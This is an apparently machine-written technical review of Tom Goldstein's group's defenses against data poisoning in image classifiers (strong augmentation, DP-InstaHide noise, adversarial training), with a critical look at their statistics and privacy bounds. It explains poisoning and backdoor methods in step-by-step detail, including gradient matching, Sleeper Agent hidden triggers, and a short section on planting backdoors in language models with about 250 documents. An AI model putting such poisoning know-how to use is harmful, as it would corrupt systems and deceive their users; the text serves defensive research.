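# Tom Goldstein's defenses against data poisoning: data augmentation and adversarial training

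## Data poisoning and how a defense against it is tested

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The risk is clearest for models trained on images or text collected from the open web, where anyone can post files for a scraper to pick up. In 2020 and 2021, Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, with Jonas Geiping, then at the University of Siegen, published three ways to train an image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) on data that may contain poison. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) cut up or blended the training images in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. In March 2021, much the same team added random noise to the blended images and claimed a guarantee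 borrowed from privacy research. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) generated new poisons in every training batch and trained the network to resist them.

The same group had also built some of the leading attacks: Poison Frogs in 2018, then MetaPoison and Witches' Brew in 2020. It therefore knew how to attack its own defenses competently, which many researchers who propose defenses don't. But the main attack it tested them against was also one it had designed.

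### Targeted, backdoor and availability attacks

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered test image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants one particular suitcase to pass as safe, and can alter only a small part of the training set. The model still classifies every other suitcase as usual, so ordinary validation doesn't detect the attack.

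A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any image that carries a chosen trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, describes a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The attacker can reuse the trigger, but has to get it into each image at test time.

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. Fowl (2022), in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, imagines a social-media company that subtly alters its users' photos before release, so that anyone who scrapes and trains on them gets a classifier that is often worse than random guessing. The victim can notice this before deployment by measuring accuracy. The Maryland defenses aim mainly at targeted and backdoor attacks, which the victim can't detect this way.

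Checking labels by hand doesn't prevent poisoning, because a poisoned image can be correctly labelled. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) altered a picture of a dog, for example, so that the network's internal features for it nearly matched those of a chosen fish picture, the target, while a person would still see a dog. Adding one such image to the training data made the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials and reduced overall accuracy by only 0.2% on average. Those trials retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. When all layers could change, a single poison failed because training altered the earlier layers until the poison's features again resembled those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisons, each with the target faintly superimposed, to reach success rates of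 up to 60%.

### The attacker's two-level problem

Training from scratch is therefore the harder case for the attacker. Write $x_i$ for the $N$ training images, $y_i$ for their labels, and $F(x,\theta)$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that is small when the network's output fits the label. The attacker adds a change $\Delta_i$ to each of $P$ images, hoping that the target $x^t$ will get the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$:

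$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta_\Delta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where }\theta_\Delta\text{ is the }\theta\text{ that minimises}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_1+\Delta_1,\theta),\,y_1\big)+\dots+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_N+\Delta_N,\theta),\,y_N\big)$$

Each pixel value may change by at most $b$ out of 255, where $b$ is the perturbation bound, and $\Delta_i$ is zero for every image that is not among the $P$ poisoned ones. (The papers write the bound as ε, which has a different meaning in privacy research.) The share of images that are poisoned, $P/N$, is the poison budget.

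The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training on the altered images. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the pixels so that the trained network gives the target the wrong label. The problem is hard because the attacker can't change $\theta$ directly, so telling whether a pixel change helps requires knowing how the whole training run would respond to it. For a deep network, differentiating through all the training steps takes too much computation to be practical.

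*MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the answer by simulating the next couple of training steps on an ensemble of 24 networks at different stages of training. It was the first clean-label attack (one that leaves the labels correct) to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. Their own shortcut, gradient matching, needs less than four GPU-hours.

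### Gradient matching, step by step

Under the rules, the attacker cannot add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. If they could, the gradient at each training step (the direction in which the parameters must move to lower the loss) would include a push toward the wrong answer. The attacker can instead look for correctly labelled images whose combined gradient points in the same direction as that push.

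1. Take a network already trained on clean data and hold its parameters fixed.
2. Compute the gradient that the target would produce if it carried the wrong label.
3. Pick $P$ training images that truly belong to the wrong class. To make a network call an otter a Labrador retriever, one alters pictures of Labradors.
4. Give them small random changes, crop and flip them at random as a victim would, and compute their summed gradient.
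5. Adjust the pixels to bring the two gradients into line, cutting any change back to the bound after each step. Do this 250 times, restart from eight random beginnings, and keep the best set.

The quantity to minimise in the fifth step is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\,g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

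The attack matches only the direction of the gradients, because their size varies enormously over training and no fixed set of images could match it throughout. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle between the two gradients stays below 90 degrees with some margin, and the steps are small enough, the victim's ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. The proof does not ensure that the angle stays that small. The attacker aligns the gradients for one network, while the victim starts from other random parameters and passes through thousands of others. In their measurements, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data.

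One of their smaller experiments shows how much this depends on guessing the victim's training procedure. Poisons made without cropping and flipping succeeded every time against a victim who used neither, but only 32.5% of the time against a victim who used both. When the attacker included the same operations while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%. Almost any change to training can therefore look like a defense if the attacker doesn't know about it.

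### The standard test and three questions

Most of the figures for the Maryland defenses come from one set-up. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, is trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equal classes. The attacker uses gradient matching with a budget of 1%, or 500 images, and a perturbation bound of 16. Each of about 20 trials has a new target, a new wrong label and a newly trained model. A trial counts as a success only if the model gives the target the label the attacker wanted, not just any wrong label. With no defense beyond flips and crops, Borgnia and colleagues measured 90% poison success and 92.08% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images.

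Gradient matching takes all its poisons from one class, so a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, or 500 images, is a tenth of that class. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8 gave 80% success, but ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 0.05% of the data is about half of one class. The attacker in these tests also knows the victim's architecture, which helps a good deal. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with a bound of 8, poisons made on a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s and 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. Poisons made on a mixture of six networks raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

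The most useful measure for comparing defenses on this test is the poison success rate under an adaptive attack, which is one built with knowledge of the defense. Usually the attacker trains a private copy of the network with the same defense and makes the poisons on that copy. Success against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense is weak evidence that it works, for the reason the cropping experiment showed. Even the rate under an adaptive attack reflects only the best attack the testers thought of.

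A defense can also reduce clean accuracy, and this loss remains even if no attack ever comes. Training can take longer too. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, it took about 16 minutes without a defense and over four hours with the slowest one, on the same type of graphics card.

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If the trials are independent, a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 20% over 20 trials, this is 8.9 percentage points, the same error Geiping and colleagues report for their 20% result. Four successes in twenty are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44% at the 95% confidence level. Zero successes don't rule out a substantial rate either, since with a true rate of 14%, twenty trials would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. A ten-point gap between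 two defenses may therefore be due to chance, although the 2021 experiments reuse the same 20 trials for each defense, which makes comparisons somewhat fairer.

Training more models per target has limited value for estimating an attack's success rate, because some targets are easier to poison than others. *Witches' Brew* used ten targets and trained eight models for each. For a small network, the attack succeeded in 86.25% of those 80 models, with a standard error of 9.4 percentage points, about the same as 13 independent trials would give.

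### Filters and DP-SGD, the defenses of 2020

The most common defense was to filter the data before training. A filter scores each training example by how unusual it is, such as by its distance from the average of its class, and discards the most unusual few percent. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found two ways to evade such filters. An attacker can place poisons close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal, or can treat the filter's threshold as a constraint and search only among poisons that pass. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% despite the filters. These were availability attacks on simple linear models, and the attacker knew the clean data and the test set, so the numbers don't apply to image networks.

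Gradient matching gets past a filter even though it isn't designed to. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with a 4% poisoning budget, which put 2,000 poisons among the 5,000 images of one class. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons. Removing 500 images of that class at random would have caught about 200.

Filters are still useful against attacks that cluster poisons around the target's features, as Poison Frogs does, because the cluster can be detected. In a 2021 test by Geiping and colleagues, in which the victim retrained only the last layer, two filters cut the success rate of a later attack of this type from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

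The other option was DP-SGD, the usual training method for differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result. It clips each gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples in the attacks they studied had longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. DP-SGD should therefore weaken the poison, because clipping limits the length of these gradients and noise obscures their direction. DP-SGD worked against single-image targeted attacks even with too little noise to give meaningful privacy, but it did little against one strong, though unrealistic, availability attack.

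Against gradient matching, Borgnia and colleagues got these results:

| Training | Poison success, ordinary attack | Poison success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

The light setting gives hardly any protection. The heavy setting works very well only when the attacker doesn't account for the noise, and it more than doubles the error rate on ordinary images, from about 8% to 18%. The 40% has a standard error of roughly 11 points if it rests on 20 trials. Some of these rates, including the 1%, can't come from exactly 20 yes-or-no outcomes, so the authors must have trained more models in some cases than their description suggests. Geiping and colleagues had found an even worse trade-off in their own tests, where reducing the attack's success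 below 15% lowered accuracy by over 20 points. The Maryland group hoped to improve on this trade-off, at first using only stronger data augmentation.

### Poisoning of language models

Data poisoning has since become a concern for language models too, where a percentage may be the wrong way to state the attacker's budget. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In their tests 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents came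 to 0.00016% of the training tokens. If this holds more widely, a bigger training set does not protect a model by diluting the poison, and defenses should be tested against a given number of poisons as well as a given share. The attacker here could write anything into the documents, a much looser constraint than a bound of 16 on each pixel. Anthropic notes that the backdoors were simple and low-stakes. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

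## Defending with mixup, CutMix and other data augmentation

Data augmentation randomly alters training images each time the network trains on them. Flips and crops are the mildest kind, and gradient matching already allows for them. From about 2017, researchers developed stronger kinds to raise accuracy, and Borgnia and colleagues tested whether these also stop poisoning. Their short paper appeared online in November 2020 and at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in 2021. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests before turning to added noise. Augmentation requires only a small change to the training code, and it works without identifying the poisoned images.

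### The four augmentations

Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of images. For $k$ images $x_1,\dots,x_k$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$, written as lists of class probabilities, the network sees

$$\hat{x}=\lambda_1x_1+\dots+\lambda_kx_k,\qquad \hat{y}=\lambda_1y_1+\dots+\lambda_ky_k$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to one. In the short paper the group drew the weights at random, with every combination equally likely. In *DP-InstaHide* it set them all to $1/k$, which made the privacy analysis easier.

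Suppose the mixture is 75% truck and 25% deer. If a pixel has a value of 200 in the truck picture and 80 in the deer picture, its value in the mixture is $0.75\times200+0.25\times80=170$. The label is also 75% truck and 25% deer, so the loss is three-quarters of the loss for "truck" plus a quarter of the loss for "deer". If an attacker had raised the truck pixel by 16, the mixed pixel would rise by only 12, or by 4 in an equal average of four images.

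Cutout blacks out a random rectangle and leaves the label alone. CutMix fills the rectangle with the same part of another image. Let $M$ be a grid the size of the image, with zeros inside the rectangle and ones elsewhere, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying pixel by pixel:

$$\text{cutout: }\ \tilde{x}=M\odot x_i,\quad \tilde{y}=y_i$$

$$\text{CutMix: }\ \tilde{x}=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\quad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

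The centre of the rectangle is random, and its sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image. With $\lambda=0.75$ and a 32-by-32 image, a 16-by-16 square of deer replaces a quarter of the truck image, and the label is again 75% truck. A rectangle centred near the edge is cut off there and covers less of the image, so the label weights should be based on the area it covers.

MaxUp makes $m$ altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss:

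$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j=1,\dots,m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x}_{i,j},\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The Maryland group used four cutouts per image. (One sentence in *DP-InstaHide* describes MaxUp as choosing the lowest loss. This must be a slip, since the short paper's formula and the description of the experiments both use the highest.) MaxUp computes the loss four times for each image. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, as a rule of thumb, training takes roughly twice as long as normal. The other three augmentations add almost no training time.

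For the gradient-matching tests, the group trained its models for 40 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 14, 24 and 35. The group started MaxUp only after the fifth epoch and switched CutMix on and off at random.

### Why mixing might stop a poison

A targeted attack barely changes the model's other answers, so the wrong label can apply only to a small region around the target. Borgnia and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw an oddly shaped district to include particular voters. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually along the straight line between any two training images. A small pocket of "Labrador" among the otters would break that pattern, so mixup should smooth it out. MaxUp may have a similar effect, because training on the worst copy of each image works somewhat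 like a penalty on steep changes in the loss.

*DP-InstaHide* also suggests that mixing images dilutes the poison. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, about 2% of two-way mixtures contain a poisoned image, and nearly all of those pair it with a clean one. Poisoned images therefore appear in training twice as often, but at half strength on average. The total amount of poison is the same, but the hope is that weak doses mixed with clean images no longer push the network in the attacker's direction.

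These experiments count successful attacks and don't measure the region around the target, so they can't confirm either explanation. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, later plotted the training loss around poisoned images and found sharp peaks there. That fits the idea that smoothing should help, although the peaks were around the poisons, not the target.

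### CutMix against a visible patch

In the simplest backdoor test, the attacker pastes a random 4-by-4 pattern somewhere in the training images of one class, say trucks. At test time the attacker pastes it onto pictures of another class, say deer, to make the network call them trucks. The attacker patches either a tenth of the class or all 5,000 images. The short paper averages four runs and *DP-InstaHide* averages 20, with different pairs of classes:

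| Share of class patched | Training | Poison success, 4 runs | Poison success, 20 runs | Clean accuracy, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No defense | 57% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% | mixup | 42% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | CutMix | 23% | 7.0% | 95.1% |
| 100% | No defense | 100% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| 100% | mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| 100% | CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When the whole class is patched, mixup does nothing, because the patch's strength still matches the share of "truck" in the label. A mixture that is 75% truck, for example, contains the patch at 75% strength. CutMix breaks this link because its rectangle can cover the patch while the label stays mostly truck, so the network has to learn what trucks look like. The rectangle can also carry the patch at full strength into a picture of a deer, where the label is mostly deer.

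This also explains the rise in clean accuracy from 85% to 94% reported in the abstract. When every truck in the training set has a patch, the network can recognise trucks by the patch alone and then fails on ordinary trucks, which are a tenth of the test set. Most of the nine-point gain comes from CutMix repairing that damage, not from improving on a model trained on clean data. The gain of 0.8 points in the 10% case is closer to what CutMix adds by itself.

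Two filters did much worse in the 10% case. They left poison success at 44% and 48.3%, about where it was without a defense, and lowered clean accuracy by two to five points.

CutMix probably has to be used from the start of training. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to use it to repair vision transformers, a newer type of image network, that already contained backdoors. Average poison success over four attacks fell only from 92.6% to 80.6%, and for a simple patch from 96.3% to 87.1%. The network and the poison budget (5%) also differed from those in the Maryland tests, so timing may not fully explain the weaker result.

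*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) makes more modest use of mixup in a backdoor defense for semi-supervised learning, where many of the training images have no labels. The defense's main steps, which include blurring the images, reduce poison success from 90% to 1% but also lower clean accuracy. Adding mixup recovers some of that accuracy and also spreads the trigger over all the classes.

### Gradient matching

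Gradient matching is a harder test, since its small changes cover the whole image. Borgnia and colleagues got these results on the standard CIFAR-10 test:

| Training | Poison success, ordinary attack | Poison success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
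| 4-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Averaging four images almost stops an attacker who doesn't expect it, but an attacker who adapts to it still succeeds more than half the time. MaxUp is the only augmentation here that works well against both. It also defends better than heavy DP-SGD against adaptive attacks and has higher clean accuracy.

The CutMix row is odd because the attack adapted to the defense does worse than the one that ignores it. The paper points out that a mixup image always contains the whole perturbation, while an attacker can't know in advance where the CutMix rectangle will fall. That could explain why adapting gains nothing, but not why it lowers the success rate by 15 points. The drop is about one standard error of the difference and may well be chance. An attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the ordinary attack,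 so a defender should plan for a 75% success rate. On that basis, cutout, mixup and CutMix all leave the attacker with a success rate between 72% and about 81%. With so few trials, none of these is clearly better than having no defense.

A stronger attack could also exceed the 20% success rate measured against MaxUp. The adaptive attacker trained a network with the augmentation, but the authors don't describe applying it again while adjusting the poisoned pixels, as gradient matching does with flips and crops. That step made a large difference in the cropping experiment, so a stronger attacker would try it.

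As with DP-SGD, some of the entries can't come from exactly 20 trials. The cutout figure is 81.25%, and *DP-InstaHide* gives 72.73% for mixup and 5.26% for MaxUp, where the short paper has 72% and 5%. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 13 out of 16, 8 out of 11 and 1 out of 19. Perhaps some runs failed or hadn't finished. If the mixup figure comes from 11 trials, its standard error is about 13 percentage points.

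The longer paper also reports an ImageNet test, with ten trials and a stated poisoning budget of 0.01% of the images. Poison success fell from 90% to 50% with two-way mixup and to 30% with four-way mixup. The two defenses rank in the same order as on CIFAR-10, but the standard errors are around 15 points, and the paper gives no separate ImageNet result for an adaptive attack.

Borgnia and colleagues also compare four-way mixup with older defenses, but their table overstates mixup's advantage. It lists 5% for four-way mixup and 86.25% for DP-SGD with light noise. The 5% is the result under the ordinary attack, while the 86.25% matches the short paper's result for DP-SGD under the adaptive attack. Under adaptive attacks, the figures are 55% for mixup and 86% for DP-SGD, so mixup still does better, but by much less.

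Augmentation worked better against Poison Frogs, where either mixup or CutMix cut the success rate from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target's features with poisons, was harder to stop. Mixup cut its success rate from 95% to 70%, and CutMix cut it to 50%.

### Is there an accuracy trade-off?

The short paper's title claims that strong augmentation works "without an accuracy tradeoff". This is true of CutMix against visible patches, but against gradient matching it is true only of the augmentations that give little protection. Cutout, mixup and CutMix each lower clean accuracy by about half a point. Four-way mixup lowers it by 4.6 points and MaxUp by 6, which raises the error rate on ordinary images from about 8% to 14%.

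The authors acknowledge the loss for four-way mixup, but they also write that the augmentation defenses lose "almost no validation accuracy" and then use MaxUp, which loses the most, as an example of how far poison success can fall. By March 2021 they had changed the wording to "only a small accuracy trade-off" in the abstract of *DP-InstaHide*. A loss of six points is small compared with the ten lost under heavy DP-SGD, but it would still be too much for many uses of an image classifier.

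Longer training might reduce the loss of accuracy, because strong augmentation usually needs more epochs to help, and the gradient-matching models were trained for only 40. In the backdoor tests, which ran for 80 epochs, the model trained with CutMix was slightly more accurate than the undefended one. The group didn't report a similar test for four-way mixup or MaxUp, so the benefit of longer training is a guess.

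### Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with no patch to cut

CutMix works against a patch that is visible in the training images. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), which Goldstein co-wrote, describes an attack that keeps the patch out of the training data. The attacker still puts a patch on images at test time, but makes the poisons by gradient matching, so that their gradient resembles the one that patched images of, say, dogs would produce if they were labeled "cat".

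Souri and colleagues added two steps to gradient matching. They chose the training images with the largest gradients as poisons, and they retrained the attacker's network on the poisoned data four times while making the poisons. They measured the success rate as the share of patched images that the network misclassifies as the attacker wants, averaged over random pairs of classes. With 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 16, the two steps raised this rate on a ResNet-18 from 34% to 85.27%. When the attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18 and the victim used a different architecture, the success rate was about 30%.

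Training with mixup left poison success at 69.75%, with a standard error of 10.77 points, and clean accuracy at 91.32%. Liu and colleagues repeat the 69.75% in a table beside an undefended rate of 83.48% from their own runs. Against either baseline, the drop is only about one standard error, so mixup may have done nothing. Liu and colleagues label this defense "strong augmentation", but Souri and colleagues tested only mixup, so the result doesn't show that CutMix or MaxUp would fail. Still, there is no particular reason to expect CutMix to repeat its success, because it worked by separating a visible patch from its label, and the training images here contain no patch.

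The earlier results for hidden backdoors had looked far better. In *DP-InstaHide*, CutMix reduced the success rate of an older hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10%, and that of a clean-label backdoor from 65% to 15%. But both attacks were much weaker. Souri and colleagues found that they succeed about 5% of the time or less when a network is trained from scratch, even without a defense.

Other defenses did reduce Sleeper Agent's success rate, but they also lowered accuracy. DP-SGD cut the success rate to 13.14%, but clean accuracy was only 70%. Liu and colleagues added two kinds of noise to each training image, one tuned to leave the network's outputs unchanged and one random. This cut the success rate to 21.52%, with 89.76% accuracy. When they adapted the attack to this defense, the success rate rose to about 31%.

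### When every image is poisoned

Mixing relies on having clean images to mix with. In an availability attack, the poisoner often alters the whole training set, which leaves only poisoned images to mix. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang, Geiping, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), another paper from the Maryland group, shows that augmentation works badly in this case.

Their attack takes a network trained on clean data and changes the pixel values of each training image by at most 8 out of 255, until that network assigns the image to another class. The image keeps its original label. For example, a picture of a dog now contains faint features that the network associates with cats. A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate those features with the label "dog", so it classifies real cats as dogs. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from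 94.56% to about 7%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

Mixup restored accuracy to only 15.86%, CutMix to 10.09% and cutout to 8.11%, although the attacker hadn't prepared for any of them. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that are altered again at each step to raise its loss, restored it to 83.01%. Having clean images for a tenth of the data also helped, bringing accuracy to 85%, but training on the clean tenth alone gave 82%.

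Recent attacks of this kind resist the standard augmentations just as well. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), cutout, CutMix and mixup left accuracy between 10% and 27% against all eight attacks tested. *ARMOR* (2025) instead finds that augmentation weakens existing availability attacks, and introduces an attack built to withstand it. The result seems to depend heavily on which augmentation the victim uses.

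MaxUp's principle of training on the copy with the highest loss has lasted better than its cutouts. UEraser, a defense from 2023, follows the same principle but distorts the images far more, for example by shuffling their colour channels. It picks the highest-loss copy only early in training, then switches to one altered copy per image. Dang, Sura and Xiong found in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026) that UEraser restored accuracy to between 84% and 90% against six availability attacks, including 88.39% against the one by Fowl and colleagues. UEraser also beat their own method, which uses gradient ascent to find the most damaging distortions. It is less reliable against newer attacks, and reached only 67% to 71% against three of them in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. Image compression restored accuracy to over 80%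 against all eight attacks in that paper, but a model trained on clean images with the same compression reached only about 83%.

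## Adding noise to mixed images: the DP-InstaHide guarantee

Tests of mixup and MaxUp can't rule out a better attack. With DP-InstaHide, the Maryland group tried to build a defense with a proof that covers every attacker, including one who knows the defense. DP-InstaHide mixes images as before, adds random noise to the mixtures, and takes its guarantee from differential privacy. The proof holds, apart from slips in the printed formulas, but at the noise levels the group used, the guarantee is far too weak to rule out any realistic attack.

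### InstaHide and the attack that broke it

DP-InstaHide takes its name from *InstaHide* (2020), a scheme that Huang, Song and colleagues designed to let organisations such as hospitals train a network together without revealing their private images to each other. Each owner mixes a private image with $k-1$ others, usually one more private image and the rest from a public collection such as ImageNet. The owner then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which are centred on zero, and never reuses the same pattern of flips. A network trained on the resulting images loses only a little accuracy.

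The flips were necessary because mixup alone hides little. Huang and colleagues showed that two mixtures that share an image have correlated pixels. An attacker can therefore find the mixtures that contain a given image and average them until the other images fade.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues undid the flips by taking the absolute value of every pixel, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). They then trained a network to recognise with 91% accuracy whether two encoded images share a source, and used it to group the encodings by source image. Each group gave them many equations for the same unknown pixels, which they solved approximately by gradient descent. The InstaHide team had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with $k=6$. The attack recovered close copies of all 100 in under an hour. Mixing in more images made the attack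 work better, because many public images average out to noise that is easy to model.

Adding data augmentation to InstaHide stops this attack, but *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2022) introduced another attack that recovers the images despite it. InstaHide had no precise guarantee that anyone could check. Borgnia and colleagues kept the mixing and replaced the flips with added noise, whose effect on privacy they could calculate.

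### The procedure

1. Draw $k$ different training images at random.
2. Average their pixel values, and average their labels.
3. Add a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$.
4. Repeat until there are $T$ noisy mixtures, and train the network only on these.

The Laplace distribution has density $e^{-|\eta|/\sigma}/(2\sigma)$, so small values of the noise $\eta$ are the most likely and its average size is $\sigma$. At a scale of 16/255, the noise changes a pixel's value by 16 on average, and by more than 48 about one time in twenty. Averaging a poisoned image with three others shrinks a poison's change of 16 to 4, so at any one pixel the noise is usually larger than the poison. But the network may still learn from the poison, because its thousands of small changes all push the network the same way, while the noise at different pixels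 tends to cancel out.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library, has a worked example of the method. It repeats the claim that DP-InstaHide "provides a differential privacy guarantee", so users who rely on this guarantee need to know how large ε is.

### Why differential privacy limits poisoning

Let $M$ be a random procedure that takes a dataset and produces some output, such as a set of noisy mixtures. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $U$ of possible outputs,

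$$P[M(D)\in U]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in U]+\delta$$

For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one training example can raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to at most about 11%. δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. DP-InstaHide uses Laplace noise, for which the limit always holds, so δ is zero.

The guarantee also covers a network trained only on the output of $M$, because its training doesn't use the original images. An attacker who alters $l$ examples can therefore change the probability that the trained network gives the target the attacker's label by a factor of at most $e^{l\varepsilon}$, since each alteration contributes a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

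Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, stated this as a bound on the attacker's cost, a number that is high when the trained model is far from what the attacker wants. If $J(D)$ is the average cost after training on clean data and $J(D')$ the average after poisoning, then for non-negative costs and δ = 0

$$J(D')\ \ge\ e^{-l\varepsilon}J(D)$$

Suppose the cost is 1 when the attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, so that $J$ is the probability of failure. With 500 poisons, keeping at least half of the original probability of failure requires $e^{-500\varepsilon}\ge 1/2$, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\ln 2/500$, or about 0.0014.

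The same theorem limits the attack's success rate directly, which is more useful for targeted poisoning. If a network trained on clean data would give the target the attacker's label 1% of the time, an ε of 0.0014 keeps the success rate under 500 poisons to 2%. Even a limit of 50% requires an ε of about 0.008. (Anyone using the formulas should take them from Ma and colleagues. The version for negative costs in the DP-InstaHide paper has the wrong sign in the exponent.)

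### Theorem 2 and its proof

The group's main theorem gives the ε of the mixing procedure. It assumes that any two images are at most 1 apart when the absolute differences of all their pixel values are added up. For a dataset of $n$ images and $T$ mixtures,

$$\varepsilon=T\max\{A,B\}\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

$$A=\log\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n}e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right),\qquad B=\log\frac{n}{n-k+k\,e^{-1/(k\sigma)}}$$

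$A$ is never smaller than $B$, as one can check by multiplying out, so ε is simply $T\cdot A$.

The proof compares the dataset with a copy that lacks one image, $x_0$. A random group of $k$ images includes $x_0$ with probability $k/n$. If the group doesn't include $x_0$, the mixture has the same distribution for both datasets. If it does, exchanging $x_0$ for another image moves the average by at most $1/k$, which changes the Laplace density by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expression inside the logarithm of $A$. The factor $T$ appears because the privacy losses of independent mixtures add up.

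Replacing the probability $k/n$ with 1, as if every mixture contained $x_0$, gives the simpler bound $T/(k\sigma)$. On CIFAR-10 with $k=4$, only one mixture in 12,500 contains $x_0$.

### Does mixing k images make the guarantee k times stronger?

The abstract of *DP-InstaHide* states that $k$-way mixup gives "at least k times stronger" guarantees than noise alone, and the abstract of a 2022 workshop version repeats it. The factor of $k$ appears in the loose bound. It does not appear in the exact formula, as these values for $T=n=50{,}000$ show:

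| Images per mixture | Loose bound, σ = 1 | Exact ε, σ = 1 | Exact ε, σ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1.72 | about 256,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1.30 | about 5,470 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 1.14 | 211 |
| 8 | 6,250 | 1.07 | 51 |
| Noise added once to each image, no mixing | – | 1.00 | 15.9 |

The usual way to release a noisy dataset is to add noise once to each image, which has an ε of $1/\sigma$. Mixing never improves on this. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms:

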